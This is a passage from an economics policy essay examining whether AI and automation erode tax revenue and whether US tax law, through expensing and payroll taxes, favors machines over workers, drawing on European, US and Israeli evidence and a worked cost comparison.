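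Their work supports Mazur's claim that relying heavily on labor taxes is risky. It also supports her opposition to a robot tax for now, because they would tax robot services only when people buy them for their own use and would not tax firms' equipment until the later stage. It gives less support to her wish to tax capital income more heavily in general. They would mainly tax profits above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, and would give taxes on ordinary returns at most a supporting role before the later stage. All of this depends on AI displacing most labor, which they do not treat as certain, since people may keep paying for some things because a human makes them.

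### Evidence from Europe

*Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on revenue. It covers 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016 and divides tax revenue into taxes on labor, capital and goods. It measures automation by the number of industrial robots and the value of computing and communications equipment, both per hour worked. It tests whether revenue changed as automation spread, controlling for fixed differences between countries, shocks that hit them all in the same year, and factors such as growth and public debt.

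Up to 2007, countries where robot use grew faster tended to have lower total tax revenue. This fits Mazur's argument, but the clearest decline was in taxes on capital. Taxes on labor also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. Income from both labor and capital declined, so a simple transfer of income from workers to more lightly taxed owners doesn't explain the result.

After 2008, the link between robots and revenue disappeared. Hötte and colleagues suggest that new jobs may eventually make up for early losses, and call it short-sighted to judge the effect on public budgets from the first phase alone. This is reasonable, but the later results cover only nine years, including a financial crisis that sharply cut capital tax revenue. They also don't show that governments recovered the revenue they had lost earlier. In a 2023 version of the paper, Hötte, Koutroumpis and Theodorakopoulos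 report that computing technology had a weak but persistent negative effect on total revenue over the whole period.

Like the studies of robots and employment, these results may not apply to present-day AI. If AI spreads faster than the older technologies did, workers will have less time to move into new jobs. European governments also raise about a third of their revenue from taxes on goods and services, so they can tax some of the gains from cheaper production when people spend them. The US federal government can recover much less revenue this way.

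### Recent revenue and official projections

Total US federal receipts rose by 3% in fiscal 2026, to a record $5.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg. In August, the Congressional Budget Office said that income and payroll tax collections were running about $75 billion above its February forecast, Fortune (2026) reported.

These totals are an imperfect measure of wages. From October 2025 to January 2026, combined income and payroll tax receipts were $124 billion higher than a year earlier, but CBO attributes only $42 billion of the increase to tax withheld at source, mostly from paychecks. The rest came from other payments, including tax on investment gains, net of refunds. When the stock market rises, total receipts can therefore grow for a while even if wages are weak. Withheld tax still grew by 4%, so there was no sign of a shrinking labor tax base in those months.

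CBO projects that receipts from payroll and corporate taxes will be stable from 2026 to 2036. It expects federal spending to reach 24.4% of GDP by 2036, driven by Social Security, Medicare and interest on the debt. These projections cover the whole budget and don't isolate the effect of automation, but they show the growing strain coming mainly from spending.

Israel's finance ministry has looked at AI more directly. On September 29, 2026, its chief economist, Shmuel Abramzon, submitted preliminary findings to the finance minister. Lior (2026) describes them in *The Treasury Against a Tax on Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynet. The ministry fears that job cuts, stagnant wages and digital services bought from abroad will reduce revenue from taxes on labor, at least in the short and medium term. It also fears that technology companies will shift profits to countries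 with better AI infrastructure, chiefly the US, and that Israel will struggle to stay competitive.

Israel's position resembles the case in the example where the machine is imported. If an Israeli firm replaces a worker with an American AI service, Israel loses the tax on the wage, while taxes on the supplier's profits and salaries may add to US revenue. Mazur's prediction is therefore less certain for the US than for countries that mostly buy their AI from abroad.

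Despite its fears, the ministry advises against a dedicated tax on robots, AI agents or computing because it expects such a tax to do far more harm than good. If the tax base does erode, it would rather raise taxes that don't fall on work, including those on vacant land and consumption, and encourage companies to distribute retained profits. Mazur would tax capital income more heavily, whereas the ministry wants to keep corporate tax no higher than is usual abroad.

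## Whether US tax law favors machines over workers

Mazur's claim that taxes cause over-automation is true only if US law taxes capital income more lightly than labor income and this difference leads firms to buy machines when workers would be cheaper. The evidence for the lighter tax is fairly good, at least for equipment and software, but there is much less evidence that it changes what firms do.

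### Effective tax rates on labor and equipment

The best-known estimates come from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). They measure the gap between what a firm gains from a little more labor or capital and what the worker or investor keeps after tax. The calculation for labor starts with both halves of the payroll tax (15.3%) and adds the average income tax of people below the top 5% of earners, about 10%. It also adjusts for benefits such as health insurance, which are untaxed but which workers value at only about 65 cents per dollar spent. The resulting gap for labor is 25.5%, or 33.5% including the public benefits people lose when they work.

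The estimate for capital starts with the tax corporations actually paid in a given year, which in 2018 was 17.5% of profits rather than the statutory 21%. It then adds the taxes that shareholders and lenders pay, and accounts for deductions for depreciation and interest. By this measure, the effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax law. The rate can be negative for a firm that borrows to buy a machine, because the firm deducts both the cost of the machine and the interest.

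Acemoglu and colleagues then use a model of the economy to estimate the best tax rates, which are 18.22% on labor and 26.65% on capital. Moving to these from the rates of the 2010s would raise employment by 4.02% and shrink the range of tasks that machines do by 4.1%. The welfare gain would be small, equivalent to a 0.38% increase in consumption. With these rates in place, no tax on automation is needed in the model, which fits Mazur's view. If Congress could not adopt them, however, the best policy in the model would include a tax on automating tasks that people still do comparatively well, a kind of tax that Mazur opposes.

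The 4.02% figure is less reliable than the tax rates because it depends on how strongly saving responds to tax. If people save much less when the government taxes capital, a high rate does more damage. In the model, a 1% rise in the share of the return investors keep increases the supply of capital by 0.65% in the long run. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, calls this assumption nonstandard and cites estimates of 6 to 14%. Robert Hall, another economist who discussed the paper, said that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10%, which was the actual rate in the 2010s. Restrepo replied that the gains hold up when the response is stronger. In the paper, labor is still overtaxed when the response is 1%, but that is far below Zwick's range. The estimate also changed substantially before publication. The estimated employment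 gain was 6.5% in a March 2020 draft, according to Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020).

### Objections to the 5% estimate

Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that the 5% figure mostly reflects timing. Expensing postpones tax, so a rate based on current payments looks too low. Zwick has a similar concern but considers it relatively uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital has fallen. Michel prefers estimates by the economist Kyle Pomerleau, which mostly put the tax rate on investment at roughly 25% to 35%. He compares these with a Treasury estimate that federal taxes take an average of 17% of labor income.

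Watson cites work by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, an article for the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank. Saez and Zucman found that capital was taxed more heavily than labor over the 20th century, and that by 2018 labor's tax rate was only slightly higher than capital's.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Saez and Zucman's averages cover all capital, including buildings and very profitable old investments. A firm deciding whether to buy a robot cares about the tax on that robot's return. Watson himself writes that expensing reduces the tax on a break-even investment to zero. When a firm expenses a $100 machine, it saves $21 in tax, as if the government had paid 21% of the price. The government later takes 21% of what the machine earns. If the machine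 earns just enough to repay its cost with interest, the government's share is worth the $21 it gave up, so it collects no net tax.

Mazur's critics therefore agree that the corporate tax on an ordinary investment in new equipment is very low. They think it should be.

### Expensing since 2017

Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2002, letting firms deduct an extra 30% of a machine's cost in the first year. It later changed the percentage several times. The December 2017 law set it at 100% for most equipment through 2022, after which it fell to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025. The tax act of July 2025 permanently restored the 100% rate for equipment acquired after January 19 of that year. Michel notes that firms can also deduct the full cost of research and new factories immediately, but must spread the cost of most other commercial buildings over three to four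 decades.

When Mazur's article appeared in 2019, full expensing was due to expire. It is now permanent, so this part of her complaint applies more strongly than it did then.

### Favored compared with what?

Michel says expensing merely gives machines the immediate deduction that wages already get. Mazur regards expensing as a preference for capital. Hemel argues that whether the law favors machines depends on which tax system it is compared with.

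In one example, a worker named Lisa earns $10 and saves her pay for a year at 10% interest. Under a 40% tax on all income, she pays $4 on her wage, invests the other $6, pays tax on the interest and ends up with $6.36 to spend. Under a 40% consumption tax, she pays nothing until she spends the money, and has $6.60 after tax. If the government instead taxes wages at 40% and interest at 20%, she has $6.48. US law resembles this last system because it taxes most capital income at a reduced rate. Savers therefore do better under US law than under a full income tax, but worse than under a consumption tax.

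This is a fair criticism of Mazur's statement that the law "undertaxes capital income", which assumes that an income tax is the right standard. Acemoglu and colleagues offer another standard, the tax rates that would make people best off, but those rates depend on the disputed assumption about saving.

Hemel's point is a weaker objection to Mazur's claim about over-automation, because the baseline for that claim is a world without taxes. We can ask whether taxes change a firm's choice between a robot and a worker without deciding whether governments should tax income or consumption.

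### A robot and a worker at the same price

Abbott and Bogenschneider imagine a robot that costs $100,000 and lasts seven years, and a worker who earns $100,000 over the same period. The firm might deduct $50,000 of the robot's cost in the first year, $30,000 in the second and the rest later. It deducts the wages evenly, as it pays them. Abbott and Bogenschneider conclude that the tax system favors the robot, because earlier deductions are worth more.

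Hemel replies that the robot and the worker don't cost the same. The firm pays for the robot today but pays the worker $14,285.71 a year. At 10% interest, it could cover all seven payments by setting aside $69,548.82 now, so the fair comparison is with a robot at that price. He then assumes that the firm can deduct the money it sets aside, as it can the price of the robot. The firm pays tax on each withdrawal from the fund, but the deduction for that year's wage cancels the tax. Either way it deducts $69,548.82 at the start, so expensing gives the robot no advantage.

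The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a pure consumption tax on business. Under US law, a firm can't deduct the money it puts into a bond, and it pays 21% tax on the interest. A 10% bond then earns 7.9% after tax, and the firm needs about $74,600 to cover the same wages.

The table extends Hemel's example with original calculations. It shows how much the firm needs today to pay for each option, after tax savings. The robot costs $69,548.82 throughout, and the firm pays wages at the end of each year.

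| Return on money set aside | How the firm deducts the robot | Cost of robot after tax | Cost of worker after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, untaxed (Hemel's assumption) | All at once | $54,944 | $54,944 |
| 10%, untaxed | Evenly over seven years | $59,391 | $54,944 |
| 7.9%, from a taxed bond | All at once | $54,944 | $58,959 |
| 7.9%, from a taxed bond | Evenly over seven years | $58,649 | $58,959 |

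Expensing is neutral if the firm's other investments are also untaxed, and ordinary depreciation is nearly neutral if they are taxed. The robot has a clear advantage when the firm can expense it but would otherwise hold a taxed bond. It then costs $4,015 less than the worker after tax, although the two cost the same before tax. The firm would choose any robot priced below about $74,600, which is 7% more than the worker costs in a world without taxes. If interest is 5% instead of 10%, that margin falls to about 4%.

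Abbott and Bogenschneider say in a footnote that the benefit arises when a firm has cash earning a low return, as many large corporations do. The advantage is the same for a firm that borrows at 10% and can deduct the interest, since its loan also costs 7.9% after tax. But Hemel is right about a firm that would otherwise spend the money on different equipment, because it could expense that equipment too.

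Expensing can cause over-automation, but probably only when the robot and the worker cost about the same. Zwick also expects a small effect. Bonus depreciation changes only the timing of deductions, so it is worth little when interest rates are low. He thinks it could explain much of US automation only if firms were very willing to replace workers with machines.

### Who bears the payroll tax

The payroll tax could matter more, but only if employers bear their half instead of recovering it through lower wages. In the earlier example of a $50,000 worker and a machine that costs $52,000 a year, the firm switches to the machine only if the firm itself bears more than about 52% of the employer's half.

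According to a 2002 survey of research that Hemel cites, the standard view is that workers bear the whole payroll tax. Hemel argues that anyone who blames the tax for automation has to explain why this view is wrong, and Mazur's argument does need such an explanation.

Studies disagree about whether cutting payroll taxes raises employment. Jonathan Gruber's *The Incidence of Payroll Taxation* (1997) found that when Chile cut payroll taxes on employers, wages rose by the full amount and employment didn't change. Saez, Schoefer and Seim's *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (2019) studied a Swedish reform that roughly halved the employer's payroll tax for young workers. Their take-home pay didn't rise relative to slightly older colleagues' pay, but their employment rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, which suggests that the tax had been discouraging firms from hiring them.

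Neither result transfers easily to the United States. Swedish firms may have been reluctant to pay people of different ages differently for the same work, but a tax on all workers doesn't raise that problem. American workers also earn larger pensions by paying in, so they may be more willing to accept lower wages. But an employer can't cut the pay of someone who already earns the minimum wage, so the payroll tax is most likely to encourage automation of the lowest-paid jobs.

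Michel, who thinks workers bear nearly all of the tax, also says it changes their behavior. If lower take-home pay leads some people to work less, employers have to offer more to fill jobs and so bear part of the cost. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a fairly strong response, with hours rising by 0.7% when the share of pay that people keep rises by 1%. On that assumption, the employee's half of the tax and the income tax also make workers more expensive to hire, and the official split between employer and employee matters little.

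### What investment tax breaks did to jobs

Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared US counties whose industries gained a lot from bonus depreciation, a tax break for machines, with counties whose industries gained less. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the study found that investment rose by 3.3% and employment by 2% in the counties that gained more, relative to the others, while wages didn't change. If such tax breaks led firms to replace workers on a large scale, employment should have fallen where the breaks were worth most.

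Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, used confidential census records to compare factories that benefited more from the tax breaks with those that benefited less. Investment and employment rose more at the factories that benefited more, but wages and productivity didn't. In a 2022 draft, Curtis and colleagues report that demand grew most for production workers, who work directly with the machines. Their explanation is that cheaper equipment lowered production costs, so factories produced more and needed more of everything, including labor.

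Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, found more harm to some workers. They studied a separate rule that lets smaller businesses expense equipment up to a yearly limit. The federal limit rose from $24,000 in the early 2000s to $500,000 by 2013, but many states were slow to adopt the increases for their own taxes. Tuzel and Zhang could therefore compare eligible and ineligible firms as states changed their rules. Eligible firms immediately bought more equipment and hired more skilled staff, then cut routine-task jobs within two years. The overall effect on employment was too small to distinguish from zero.

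The results for factory workers and routine workers may differ because the machines differ. A new press needs an operator, while new office software may do a clerk's whole job. If so, the study of routine jobs is probably the better guide to AI's effects, although AI can also do non-routine work.

These studies are good evidence against the idea that tax breaks for machines destroy jobs overall, but weaker evidence against over-automation, because a firm can automate too many tasks and still hire more people as it grows. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s increased automation and still raised employment by 1.01%. Each extra job cost the government $162,851 in lost revenue. A labor tax cut of the same size would have raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 per job, partly because it would have reduced automation.

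That comparison comes from a model, not from observed firms. When economists discussed the paper in 2020, Olivier Blanchard said he was disappointed that it had so little direct evidence on how relative taxes affect automation. He pointed out that tax rates differ between countries, industries and types of investment, so researchers should be able to check whether firms automate more where the tax advantage is larger. Tuzel and Zhang come closest to such a test, but they counted jobs and equipment and did not measure whether the displaced workers would have been cheaper than the machines without taxes.
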